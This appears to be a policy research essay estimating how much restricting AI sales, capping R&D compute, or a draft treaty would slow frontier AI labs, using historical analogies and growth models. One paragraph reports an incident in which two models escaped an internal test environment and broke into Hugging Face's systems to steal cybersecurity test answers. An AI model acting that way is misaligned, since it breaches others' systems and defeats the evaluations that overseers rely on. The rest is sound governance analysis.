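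When revenue changes, companies may adjust their research more at first than in the long run. In 2003 Congress passed a law extending Medicare, the American health program for people over 65, to cover prescription drugs from 2006. Early clinical trials rose by 2.4% to 4.7% for each 1% of extra revenue, starting before the coverage began. Filson and colleagues expect such an increase to fade, because companies see that many new drugs will soon be competing for the same patients. If AI sales fell, labs might similarly cut research sharply at first, then spend more once some rivals had left the market.

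### When Medicare began to negotiate prices

In 2022 Congress let Medicare negotiate the prices of some of its best-selling drugs. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the effects of laws for Congress, expected this and related rules to reduce innovation only slightly. CBO (2023) estimated that worldwide revenue from new drugs would fall by 1% to 3%, and that 13 out of 1,300 new drugs would be lost over 30 years. It also found that the share of venture capital going to drug companies did not fall systematically after the law passed.

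In *CBO's simulation model of new drug development* (Adams 2021), a 15% to 25% cut in expected returns on the most lucrative fifth of drugs leads to 0.5% fewer new drugs a year in the first decade and 8% fewer in the third. The early effect is small because companies finish developing drugs they have already started. Frontier labs release new models every few months, so they have fewer years of products already in development, though their savings and compute contracts would also delay the effect.

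The National Pharmaceutical Council, an industry group, reports a much larger effect. Its *Do Early Signals Persist?* (2026) finds that companies started 144 trials of approved drugs per month before the law and 92 per month after it, a fall of 36.6%. But government-funded trials, which the law should hardly affect, fell by 28.3%. If industry trials had fallen by as much, there would have been about 103 per month, so the extra fall is only about 12%.

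NPC included only drugs approved by March 2026, which probably explains some of the shared decline. A drug that entered trials in 2016 had ten years to win approval, while one that entered in 2025 had about a year, so the count would tend to fall toward the end even without a new law. NPC also estimated the change from the earlier trend, and found an immediate drop of about 12 industry trials a month, followed by a further decline of 1.4 each month. It found no significant change in government trials.

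NPC's comparison of two kinds of cancer drug is more convincing. Pills and other small-molecule drugs become eligible for negotiation seven years after approval. Biologics, which are made from living cells, become eligible after eleven. Trials of the small-molecule drugs fell by 3.4 a month more than the biologics' trend would predict. This suggests that companies move research away from products when a law shortens the time those products are profitable.

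So-Yeon Kang of Georgetown University counted all industry-sponsored trials, not just those of approved drugs. She told Health Affairs' *A Health Podyssey* that the total stayed roughly level from 2015 to 2024, apart from swings during the pandemic. Companies with drugs in Medicare's price negotiations started fewer trials, and other companies filled the gap. The National Pharmaceutical Council objects that counting every trial worldwide hides the effect, because most trials have little to do with the negotiation law. For someone who wants to slow a whole field, though, the total matters more than who runs the trials.

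The affected companies cut back before the first negotiated prices took effect in 2026. Kang thinks they acted early because being selected for negotiation removed their uncertainty about future revenue, and they plan trials using forecasts for two or three years ahead. AI labs could respond just as early to a law they were sure would last.

Medicare price negotiation was a mild shock to drug makers. The negotiated drugs bring in only about 10% of their makers' revenue, according to a Bentley University study reported in Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). CBO has since found, in *Developments in CBO's Projections for Medicare Part D* (2026), that negotiation has saved the government less than CBO first estimated.

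A rule that shortens the time a company can sell without competition could do more harm. *Valuation of Regulatory Risk on Pharmaceutical R&D* (Corzo Santamaria, Portela and Schwartz, 2026) calculates that losing two years of exclusive sales is about as bad for a drug project as losing 30% of its cash flow, and that research investment would eventually fall by 10% to 25%. Frontier models have much shorter lives than drugs. If rivals overtake a model after six months, a two-month wait for approval would take away a third of its time in the lead, unless the rivals have to wait as well.

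### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The European Union approved a genetically modified crop for planting in October 1998 and did not approve another until 2010. A moratorium on new approvals began in 1999. Researchers could still apply to run field trials, but applications fell from 254 in 1998 to 61 in 2001, according to Nature Biotechnology's *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research*, while the United States was receiving 900 to 1,100 a year.

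Field trials come late in a crop's development, so laboratory research may have fallen less than the trials did. But the NZ Herald reported that, in a survey for the European Commission, 61% of companies and 39% of universities and research institutes had canceled projects. The survey's lead researcher, Klaus Menrad, expected companies to move their research out of Europe if the moratorium continued. The German chemical company BASF did so in 2012, when it moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina.

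Lost sales can't explain all of this, since universities had few sales to lose. CORDIS's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials* reports that about 22% of those surveyed gave legal uncertainty as their main reason for canceling projects. Activists also destroyed trial plots. Environment Daily's *New EU rules fail to halt fall in GM research* (2004) reports that trials kept declining in most member states even after revised rules came into force in 2001, and that fear of attacks still discouraged planting.

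Public money didn't fill the gap. The EU spent about €200 million on GM research between 2001 and 2010, but much of it went to studying whether the crops were safe. Europe lost much of its research but did little to stop the technology, because farmers elsewhere kept planting GM crops. The worldwide area reached almost 60 million hectares in 2002, according to CORDIS's *Strong decrease in field trials with genetically modified plants in the EU*, and about 190 million by 2019.

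AI labs would have less reason to move than seed companies did. A seed company has to test maize in the soil and climate where farmers will grow it, but a lab can train a model in California and sell it in Tokyo. If the EU restricted AI, American labs would lose only their European sales. If the United States restricted sales at home, its labs could stay there and sell abroad, unless the law also covered exports. Either way, research would probably fall by less than Europe's crop trials did.

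### Supersonic airliners

In April 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration barred civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over American land, mainly because of sonic booms. Companies could still design supersonic airliners and fly them at full speed over the ocean.

The industry was already in trouble before the ban. Congress had stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, and Boeing gave it up. In January 1973, Pan Am and TWA had dropped their options to buy Concorde, which the British and French governments had paid to develop. Fuel prices soared that autumn. The two countries' national airlines flew Concorde from 1976 to 2003, but no other airline bought one. The Soviet Union's supersonic airliner carried passengers for less than a year.

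An elasticity of R&D spending to market size is little use for supersonic airliners, because a manufacturer has to spend billions before it sells the first one. When supersonic flight was restricted to ocean routes, those routes could not repay that cost, and commercial development stopped almost completely. Frontier training also has a large upfront cost, but a lab that loses one use of AI can still fund training from many others.

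Governments continued to fund some supersonic research. NASA studied supersonic airliners with Boeing and other companies through most of the 1990s, and air forces kept buying faster and better fighters. The fighters did little for airline passengers, because a fighter does not have to carry a hundred people cheaply. Military funding would help commercial AI much more, because an army and a bank can use much the same language model.

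Private investors came back while the ban was still in force. Boom, an American company founded in 2014, raised money for an airliner that would fly supersonic over the oceans, and its test aircraft broke the sound barrier in January 2025. That June President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to lift the ban, 52 years after it began.

### Nuclear power in the United States

American nuclear rules grew stricter through the 1970s. A 1971 court decision forced regulators to examine each plant's environmental effects more thoroughly. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, regulators required many further changes, including at plants already under construction.

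Delays were expensive for power companies because they built with borrowed money. At 10% interest, $1 billion borrowed at the start of construction grows to $1.6 billion after five years and $2.6 billion after ten. An AI lab waiting for approval has a similar problem, since it keeps paying for its chips while they become outdated.

American power companies canceled more than 100 reactors, including every one ordered from 1974 until the industry's revival in the 2000s. Stricter rules were only part of the reason. Demand for electricity was also growing more slowly than the companies had expected, and interest rates were high. Two reactors in Georgia were the first that American companies both started and finished after the revival began. They opened in 2023 and 2024, years late and far over budget.

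Other countries kept building reactors. France's state-owned power company built more than 50 in about 25 years, using designs derived from an American one. South Korea and later China built many more. The US government continued to pay for naval reactors and for research at its national laboratories, and it funded an advanced civilian reactor in Tennessee until Congress stopped the project in 1983. None of this brought back the commercial market. Most reactors under construction today still belong to a family of designs developed before 1970.

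Nuclear companies learn a great deal by building plants, so a country that stops building them gets worse at it. AI labs can learn without selling anything, because their models, unlike reactors, help with the research. A licensing system as strict as the one for nuclear power could still ruin the business of selling AI, but it would slow research less unless it also covered training and internal deployment.

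### For-profit tutoring in China

In July 2021 the Chinese government ordered companies that tutored children in school subjects to become non-profit. It also barred them from raising money on the stock market and from teaching those subjects on weekends and holidays. Officials wanted to reduce the pressure on children and the cost to parents.

When news of the order leaked on July 23, before the government published it, shares in TAL Education fell by 71% in New York, Gaotu by 63%, and New Oriental by 54%. New Oriental later said that it had dismissed 60,000 people and that its revenue had fallen by 80%. By early 2022, more than 90% of China's physical tutoring centers for school subjects had closed or changed their business. Venture capital for Chinese education companies, around $10 billion in 2020, largely stopped.

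The state told schools to offer more help after class and built a free national website for lessons, but it let the companies shrink and did not replace the money. Many parents hired private tutors illegally, often at higher prices. The parents' money now went to individual teachers, who do not develop software.

China's ban on for-profit tutoring shows how quickly investment can collapse when investors believe a government will enforce such a ban. It is weaker evidence about research, because tutoring companies mostly spent their money on teachers and advertising. They moved what they did develop to legal products. TAL sold learning tablets and in 2023 announced MathGPT, a language model for mathematics, while New Oriental began selling farm produce by live video. A frontier lab would have many more legal products to choose from, so a government would have to ban profit from AI in general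 to have the same effect on its investors. China's government also had no military reason to protect tutoring companies, as a government might have for frontier labs.

### When AI itself lost its funding

British AI research lost much of its public funding after a report by the mathematician James Lighthill, which the Science Research Council published in 1973. Lighthill argued that AI programs solved only toy problems, and that their methods failed on real ones because the number of combinations to consider grew too fast. The council cut its support, and AI research continued at only a few British universities.

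The robotics work at Edinburgh, then among the best in the world, suffered badly, but cheaper work there survived. Edinburgh researchers helped develop the programming language Prolog, and Geoffrey Hinton, later a pioneer of modern AI, stayed to finish a doctorate on neural networks. Large-scale funding returned in 1983, after a ten-year gap, when Britain started the Alvey program, worth £350 million over five years. It did so mainly because Japan had announced an ambitious computing project.

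A commercial market for AI failed in the late 1980s. Companies had bought expert systems, which applied rules collected from human specialists, along with expensive computers built to run them. By 1987 ordinary workstations could do the same work for much less, and the market for the special machines collapsed. Many expert systems were also costly to keep up to date. At about the same time, the Pentagon's research agency cut its spending on AI because it was disappointed with its own results.

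The makers of those machines and many start-ups disappeared, but much of the research that matters today continued. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a neural network to read handwritten digits, and banks later used the technology to process checks. IBM's chess computer beat the world champion in 1997. Some researchers called their work machine learning or pattern recognition, partly because funders had come to distrust the term "AI". Investors did not return on a large scale until the early 2010s, more than 20 years after the collapse.

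Computers improved enormously in the meantime because people bought them for other purposes. In 2012, Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. They used a mostly decades-old method to train a neural network on two graphics cards made for video games, which fits Miles Brundage's point that video games helped make computing cheaper. AI now accounts for much of the demand for advanced chips, so a long fall in AI spending would slow chip improvement more than it did in the 1990s.

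Funders withdrew in both AI winters because AI had disappointed them. A restriction on sales would instead cut revenue from products that customers still wanted to buy, so investors would be more likely to wait for the restriction to be repealed. On the other hand, a few researchers with ordinary computers could keep the field going in 1975 or 1990. A frontier lab now spends billions of dollars a quarter, and no university could take over that work.

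## How much would smaller budgets slow frontier progress?

A restriction that cost frontier labs a fifth of their sales would probably slow them by ten days to five months, even if nobody replaced the money. If a stricter one kept their research budgets from growing for a year and a half, they might end up four to 13 months behind. The ranges are wide because researchers disagree about how much algorithmic progress depends on computing power and how much AI will speed up its own development.

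### More chips, cheaper chips and better algorithms

Labs improve their models by using more chips, buying chips that do more per dollar, and finding algorithms that need less computation for the same result. Researchers often combine the three in one measure called effective compute. If a new training method halves the computation a model needs, a lab's effective compute doubles with the same chips.

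Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the cost of training frontier models has been growing 3.5× a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49× a year. Multiplied together, these roughly account for the growth in training compute, about 5× a year since 2020. Estimates of algorithmic progress are less certain, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2× to 6× a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) conservatively puts the growth of effective compute at about 10× a year.

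If spending on training stopped growing while chips and algorithms improved at their usual rates, training compute would grow 1.49× a year instead of 5×. Effective compute would grow 3× to 9× a year instead of 10× to 30×, depending on the estimate for algorithms. It would double 47% to 64% as often as usual.

A budget cut first affects the number of chips a lab has, but not all at once. A lab can stop renting spare chips within weeks, but a gigawatt data center takes about two years to build, so a lab that cuts its plans now could still be receiving previously ordered capacity in 2028.

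Chips get cheaper through the chip industry's designs and factories, which a fall in AI spending affects much later. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five years to build. A lab also has to buy better chips to benefit from them, whereas a better algorithm lets it get more out of every chip it already has. Algorithmic progress would slow gradually, as researchers ran fewer experiments.

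The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5× a year. If worldwide spending on them stopped growing, total installed computing power would still grow about 1.9× in the first year and 1.7× in the second, ignoring chips that wear out, because each year's purchases add to the chips already running. A lab that rents its chips is less protected, since a flat bill buys more computing power only when prices fall.

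### Models of investment

Disappointing sales could slow investment even without a law restricting deployment. The safety report warns that if large investments in AI fail to generate revenue, companies may sharply reduce them. Training compute would then grow much more slowly, and further gains would depend more on algorithms. The report also includes scenarios from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In one scenario, progress halts by 2030, and the possible causes include a significant drop in AI investment. Neither passage estimates how much a given loss of revenue would slow progress.

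Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is more precise. It is a model of the world economy in which investment pays for chips and research, these produce effective compute, and effective compute lets AI take over more of the tasks people do. Algorithms improve at the rate

$$\frac{\dot S}{S} = \theta\, S^{-\phi}\, I^{\lambda},$$

where $S$ is their efficiency, $I$ is spending on software research, and $\theta$ sets how productive that research is. If $\phi$ is positive, improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better. If $\lambda$ is 0.5 (an invented value), a 20% cut in spending slows improvement by about 11%.

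GATE is poorly suited to studying a sales restriction because it has no labs, customers or investors. An imaginary planner chooses the level of investment across the whole economy that maximizes the value of people's consumption over time. This planner can behave very differently from real investors. The optimal investment in AI today under GATE is $25 trillion, a result that Epoch AI itself calls dubious.

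A user could imitate a restriction in GATE with an optional setting that makes the planner undervalue AI research. But the user would have to decide how strongly the restriction discourages investment, which is the main thing a legislator would want to find out. Epoch AI also says that others could extend GATE to cover taxes and subsidies.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares frontier labs with developers who have a small, fixed budget. It argues that frontier compute can keep growing exponentially only if revenue grows fast enough to justify the cost, as it has so far. If revenue stops growing that fast, the gap in compute between the two groups may shrink.

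Their main finding is that the importance of this gap depends on what people measure. Developers with small budgets eventually catch up on measures that have a ceiling, such as the score on a fixed exam. But a richer lab can stay ahead indefinitely on measures without a ceiling, such as the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete. A smaller budget would therefore do more to delay agents that work alone for months than chatbots that answer exam questions correctly.

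### A forecast for slower compute growth

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives the most direct estimate. It measures progress by METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

In their model, the time horizon $Y$ depends on training compute $C$ multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms $A$. Algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute $E$. In the long run, $A$ grows at $\lambda/\beta$ times the rate at which $E$ grows, where $\lambda$ measures the returns to experiments and $\beta$ how quickly ideas get harder to find. If training and experiments keep their shares of R&D compute, then

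$$\text{growth of } Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) \times \text{growth of R\&D compute}.$$

Whitfill and colleagues estimate $\gamma$ at about 0.45 and use 0.95 for $\lambda/\beta$. Compute therefore counts almost twice, through larger training runs and through better algorithms. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does that of the time horizon. If the lab keeps hiring researchers at its usual rate, the time horizon's growth rate falls by about 45% instead.

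The value of $\gamma$ also shows how much the estimated effect of a cut depends on the measure of capability. With 30% less training compute and the same algorithms, an agent that could have managed ten-hour tasks would manage tasks of about eight and a half hours. Fogelson and colleagues cite a scaling law in which halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. Under that law, the same 30% cut would raise a 10% error rate only to about 10.6%.

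To test part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 that differ in size but use the same algorithms. Time horizons rose with training compute roughly as the model predicts. But two families are thin evidence, and the gains leveled off somewhat among the largest versions.

They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Agents that succeed at one-month tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. For one-week tasks, the delay is two years, or seven if returns to compute diminish.

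Those dates now look too late, with or without a slowdown. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the time horizon of closed models, which only their developers can run, has been doubling every five and a half months. The proportional rule is more useful than the dates, and it rests on the assumption that experiments are the bottleneck in algorithmic progress.

### Do better algorithms need more chips?

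There is good evidence that smaller budgets would slow frontier progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes: the switch to transformers, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. Both save a larger share of computation in large training runs than in small ones. Some of what looks like steady algorithmic improvement may therefore result from growing budgets, and a lab that stopped scaling up would stop getting those gains.

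Some methods also can't be discovered on a small budget. Calero observes in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* that training models to reason step by step would not have worked with a model as small as GPT-2 (2019), no matter how many experiments a lab ran.

A shortage of chips can make researchers more inventive. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) credits the Chinese lab DeepSeek with techniques that save computation, and suggests that labs with few chips take more risks on unusual ideas. But it finds that many of the most notable advances, including reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of chips. Smaller budgets would probably lead labs to use chips more efficiently, but not by enough to make up for the experiments they could no longer run.

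### When AI does the research

Whitfill and colleagues rule out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms so quickly that progress accelerates without more chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a future closer to that. It starts with AI that has automated coding and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability $F$ rises from 0 to 1 at the rate

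$$\dot F = \phi(F)\,(xK)^{1/2},$$

where $K$ is the lab's total compute and $x$ is the share it gives to capability research. The square root means that four times as much compute only doubles the pace. But $\phi$ grows with capability, so by the end research goes ten times as fast as at the start with the same chips. If compute quadruples every year, the whole journey takes about 18 months, and the second half only three of them.

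By these equations, a budget cut matters much more early than late. If compute stopped growing at the start, reaching the endpoint would take about 32 months. If it stopped growing halfway, the second half would take about a week longer.

Automating AI research could also make money more important. AI researchers run on chips, so a lab that replaces people with them spends less on salaries and more on compute. They also produce more ideas than the lab can afford to test. However, even millions of automated researchers may hit limits on how much work they can do in parallel, according to a July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *The future of AI*. Those limits would slow progress at every lab, including those with the most money.

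### From budget cuts to months

Company accounts suggested that losing a fifth of sales would force OpenAI to cut R&D by about 6% and Anthropic by around 30%, if neither used savings or new investment. Suppose R&D compute falls by the same percentage and would otherwise quadruple every year. If growth then continues at its usual rate from the lower level, a lab with a fraction $x$ less compute than planned reaches each level of compute late by

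$$\frac{\ln\frac{1}{1-x}}{\ln 4} \text{ years}.$$

The table shows how far behind schedule the lab would be after 18 months. The first column of results uses the proportional rule, and the second uses the model in which AI speeds up research.

| R&D compute | Months behind, Whitfill and colleagues | Months behind, *Agreements Have a Clock* |
|---|---|---|
| 6% less than planned | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 30% less than planned | 3 | 2 |
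| Doubles each year instead of quadrupling | 9 | 3 |
| Grows 1.49× a year (flat budget, cheaper chips) | 13 | 4 |

The first column is probably too high for a restriction that has just begun. The proportional rule assumes that algorithms adjust to a cut immediately, and it leaves out the researchers a lab would keep hiring. Chips that used to serve customers would also offset part of the loss at first. The second column assumes that AI has already fully automated coding, so it describes a somewhat later stage than today's.

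The same cut delays a lab longer if its compute is growing more slowly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) finds that OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the world's supply of chips, which they can do only until they use most of that supply. If a lab's compute grew 2.5× a year instead of 4×, a 30% cut would put it almost five months behind.

These delays are for one lab, and the frontier may be delayed by less. If Anthropic led OpenAI by a month and fell three months behind its own schedule, OpenAI could take the lead, leaving the frontier delayed by little more than a month.

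### Followers who copy the leaders

Many developers stay close to the frontier partly by distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the best closed models on December 3, 2026. Mozilla estimates that the usual gap is a little over four months.

*Keeping up with the GPTs* tentatively estimates that distilling a leading model lets a follower reach similar capabilities with several times less compute. According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model, others can distill from the copy.

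But distillation needs an existing model to learn from, so it can't advance the frontier by itself, as the safety report notes. If the leaders slowed, their followers would soon have less to copy. mtslive suggests that slowing American labs might therefore slow progress worldwide without a treaty, though the post calls this speculation.

Suppose a follower is four months behind a leader whose pace falls by half. If the follower keeps its usual pace, it catches up in eight months. Then it has to do its own research, perhaps with a tenth of the compute the leader used to have. By the square-root rule, it would move at about 32% of the leader's old pace, slower than the leader's current 50%. The follower would fall behind again and go back to copying, unless a government gave it far more chips.

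A restriction on deployment could also slow followers by denying them access to the models they would distill. If a law keeps the newest models off the market, other developers can't train on the models' outputs. If it only stops American hospitals or banks from using the models, foreign developers could still sign up as customers and distill them. They would catch up, offer similar models for less, and take more revenue from the labs.

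### What builds up during a funding squeeze

A ban on large training runs creates a large overhang, because chips get cheaper and algorithms improve while labs wait. Calero expects the jump in capabilities when such a ban ends to make up for some but not all of the lost time.

Less unused potential builds up when labs are merely short of money, because they still use each new algorithm as soon as they find it and train the best model they can afford. The main things that accumulate are investors' money that went elsewhere, better chips the labs couldn't buy, and methods that help only in larger training runs.

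Chipmakers do not stockpile chips that nobody has ordered. They learn by producing in volume, so a long fall in demand also slows how quickly chips improve. Calero calls this overhang decay and expects it to matter over five years but hardly at all over six months. If demand for chips exceeds supply when the restriction begins, other buyers will take the chips that the labs give up, and the chip industry may not slow down at all.

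Other buyers of compute would make recovery faster after a restriction ended. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Labs with new funding could outbid some of the other users within months, without waiting for new data centers.

A lab whose compute would have quadrupled every year, but whose budget stays flat for two years, ends up with 2.2 times its original compute instead of 16 times, a shortfall of a factor of seven. Once the restriction ends, the lab can close much of that gap quickly if enough chips are for rent, but it may need two years or more if the industry has stopped building. If it is 12 months behind when the restriction ends and then advances at one and a half times its normal pace for a year, the lasting delay is six months.

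That faster year could come at a bad moment. Calero argues that extra time is most valuable in a critical window, when AI is close to dangerous capabilities and safety researchers can study systems much like the dangerous ones. If a restriction ends shortly before that window, labs may move through it faster than they would have without any restriction. Keeping the restriction in place would avoid this, but if AI is doing most of the research by then, smaller budgets may add only days of extra time.

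## Would direct limits on training work better?

Direct limits on training and research would slow frontier labs more reliably than lost sales would, and people could keep most of the AI they already use. But strict limits would be much harder to enact. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress and OpenAI's chief executive responded favorably, but the delays Anthropic accepted for itself last only weeks.

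### Calero's cap on research computing

In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* (June 2026), Felipe Calero asks which tools a government should use if it sees strong evidence of catastrophic risk, mass unemployment, or AI that improves itself faster than society can adapt. He is not sure that anyone should slow AI down, but if a government does, he would have it act on whatever causes the harm. Catastrophic risk comes mainly from more capable models, so he would limit the research that produces them. Job losses depend on how intensively employers use AI, so he would tax deployment.

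His main tool is a yearly cap on each company's R&D compute, with a tax that rises as the company approaches the cap. For example, using made-up rates, a government might cap each company at 100 units and charge no tax on the first 50, 50% on the next 30 and 100% on the last 20. Small companies would pay no tax, while a lab already using 80 units would run another experiment only if it expected the results to be worth at least twice the price of the compute.

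The cap is meant for dangers that might appear suddenly at some level of capability, and the tax for harms that grow gradually. A cap limits the amount of research but not the cost to the industry, so a government that sets it too low could do great economic damage. A tax makes the cost more predictable and lets the most valuable research continue, but it slows labs less as they become willing to pay more.

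A further limit, on the compute in any single training run, would back up the cap on R&D compute. The final run uses only about a tenth of a lab's R&D compute, so without this limit a lab could obey the R&D cap and still put everything into one run about ten times as large. The limit would also take effect immediately, whereas reducing experiments slows the improvement of algorithms only gradually. Companies could earn a higher R&D cap with an approved safety case, a documented argument that they can manage faster progress.

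Calero would tax deployment only if AI were visibly replacing workers. The tax rate would rise with capability if the most capable models were replacing most of those workers, and would be flat if all models were contributing. He accepts that lower revenue would also slow research, but unlike a limit on training, it would not control capability directly.

The estimates of delay support him. A moderate loss of sales might delay a lab by a few months, and investors could prevent that delay by providing more money, but their money could not exempt the lab from a cap on training.

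### The draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every intellectual task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives its limits, which count the arithmetic operations used in training:

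- Above $10^{22}$ operations, inspectors must approve and monitor the training.
- Above $10^{23}$, no one may carry out post-training, which means further training of an existing model.
- Above $10^{24}$, no one may train a model at all.

These limits are far below the amount of compute that developers already use. By 2025 they had trained about 30 models with more than $10^{25}$ operations each, beginning with GPT-4. On chips that cost $2 an hour and perform $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, a run of $10^{24}$ operations costs about $1.4 million, which a frontier lab could still spend after any plausible loss of sales.

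The treaty would also move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. At the same speed, 16 chips would need 18 days to reach the first threshold and five years to reach the last.

Limits on training would not be enough if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. After three years, a run of $10^{24}$ operations would achieve what takes $2.7 \times 10^{25}$ today. Inspectors would then have to monitor clusters 27 times smaller, which would mean tracking single chips. The treaty therefore also bans research into much more efficient training methods and better AI chips. Its drafters call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea," but see no other way to make the halt last.

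| | Restriction on sales | Cap on R&D compute | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | Ten days to five months if sales fall by a fifth | Three to nine months after 18 months if compute doubles instead of quadrupling | Potentially decades, if countries comply |
| Useful AI lost | Banned uses, immediately | Better models, for a time | New general-purpose models, perhaps for decades |
| Main way around it | Investors or governments replace the money | Labs disguise research or split into several companies | Countries run secret projects or stay outside |
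| Who must agree | A state legislature, for narrow rules | Probably Congress | The United States and China |

### Useful AI and dangerous research

The most serious objection to the strategy is that a sales restriction can deprive people of useful AI while the most dangerous work continues inside the labs. Different critics make the two parts of this objection. Calero makes the first part, about the loss of useful AI, when he criticizes flat token taxes and limits on data centers. He adds that a ban on new data centers would hurt specialized systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

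*Why we should regulate AI before deployment*, from the Centre for Future Generations, argues that if a law prevents a lab from releasing a dangerous model, the model still exists on the lab's computers, where someone could steal it or release it by mistake. A lab may build such a model by accident, or on purpose to study it.

Limiting labs to harmless-looking uses has a similar flaw, according to *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, a page accompanying Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its example is a suggestion that a very persuasive AI could talk the world's politicians into banning dangerous AI. An AI that could do that would already be dangerous, even without robots or a laboratory.

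An incident in July 2026 supports this objection. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an internal test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. One was, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a ban on selling it would have made no difference.

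Supporters of deployment rules can reply that these rules prevent harm even if they don't slow frontier research. A law that keeps a chatbot from giving a suicidal teenager dangerous advice is worth having for that reason alone. Such rules add less protection where the law already covers the harm, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that many foreseeable misuses of AI, such as identity fraud, are already illegal. Rules aimed at frontier developers can also reduce everyday harms. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that many measures against catastrophic risks would also make ordinary products more reliable.

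Direct limits on training also do harm, but later than limits on deployment do. A ban on AI diagnosis takes away a tool that a hospital has now. MIRI's treaty lets the hospital keep that tool and buy new specialized ones, but it may wait decades for a better general-purpose model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a delay of even one year would lead to many preventable deaths.

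Training limits may also come too late to work alone. Scher and colleagues write that governments would have to control inference as well if a model could cause a catastrophe merely by running, or if AI could do much of AI research. Anthropic's models already led about a quarter of its AI research in September 2026, so a government that wanted to slow progress might soon have to limit how labs use their existing models.

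### Ways around a limit

A lab can fully obey a sales restriction and keep training with investors' money, but it can get around an R&D cap only by cheating or finding a loophole. Calero describes several loopholes, such as splitting a company in two to claim a cap for each half, which would work unless the government counts related companies together. A company could also relabel research as customer service. Calero would count toward the cap any computing that the company controls and that benefits its research, including failed experiments, but he concedes that cases such as generating training data are hard to classify.

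Even if labs complied honestly with limits on training, published research would keep improving everyone's algorithms, and a cap on each company would hold back only the leaders while others caught up.

Bans on particular kinds of research are even harder to define. Some proposals would pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process that produces better AI. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether such a pause would cover a coding agent that improves a training program, or one that runs experiments and selects the best results. He is skeptical of new AI regulation, but supporters of a ban would have to answer the same questions. A compute cap avoids some of these questions because it limits how much research a lab does, regardless of topic.

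China could also catch up during any American slowdown. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American labs stopped, because Chinese labs rely heavily on American models and algorithms. Scher and colleagues expect catching up to take about six months. A sales restriction would carry the same risk to the extent that it slowed American labs at all.

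### Which labs would lose most

A sales restriction could do the most harm to the most careful labs. It would cut Anthropic's budget by a larger share than OpenAI's, and would barely affect the advertising revenue that supports Google DeepMind and Meta. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to its work. It also promised, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve later ones.

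Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the promise hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that only six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely powerful AI, in which case six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days.

Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for each model generation, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Over six generations, that would add 12 to 18 months if each wait delayed the next model by its full length. This is substantial, since Amodei believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Parekh adds that Anthropic is delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and that its shares rose about 8% after the announcement. Investors evidently did not expect such mild limits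 to hurt the company.

A severe sales restriction might still leave Anthropic better placed than OpenAI, because Anthropic has enough savings to last for years. The outcome for cautious labs therefore depends on how long the restriction lasts and how much money each lab has when it starts.

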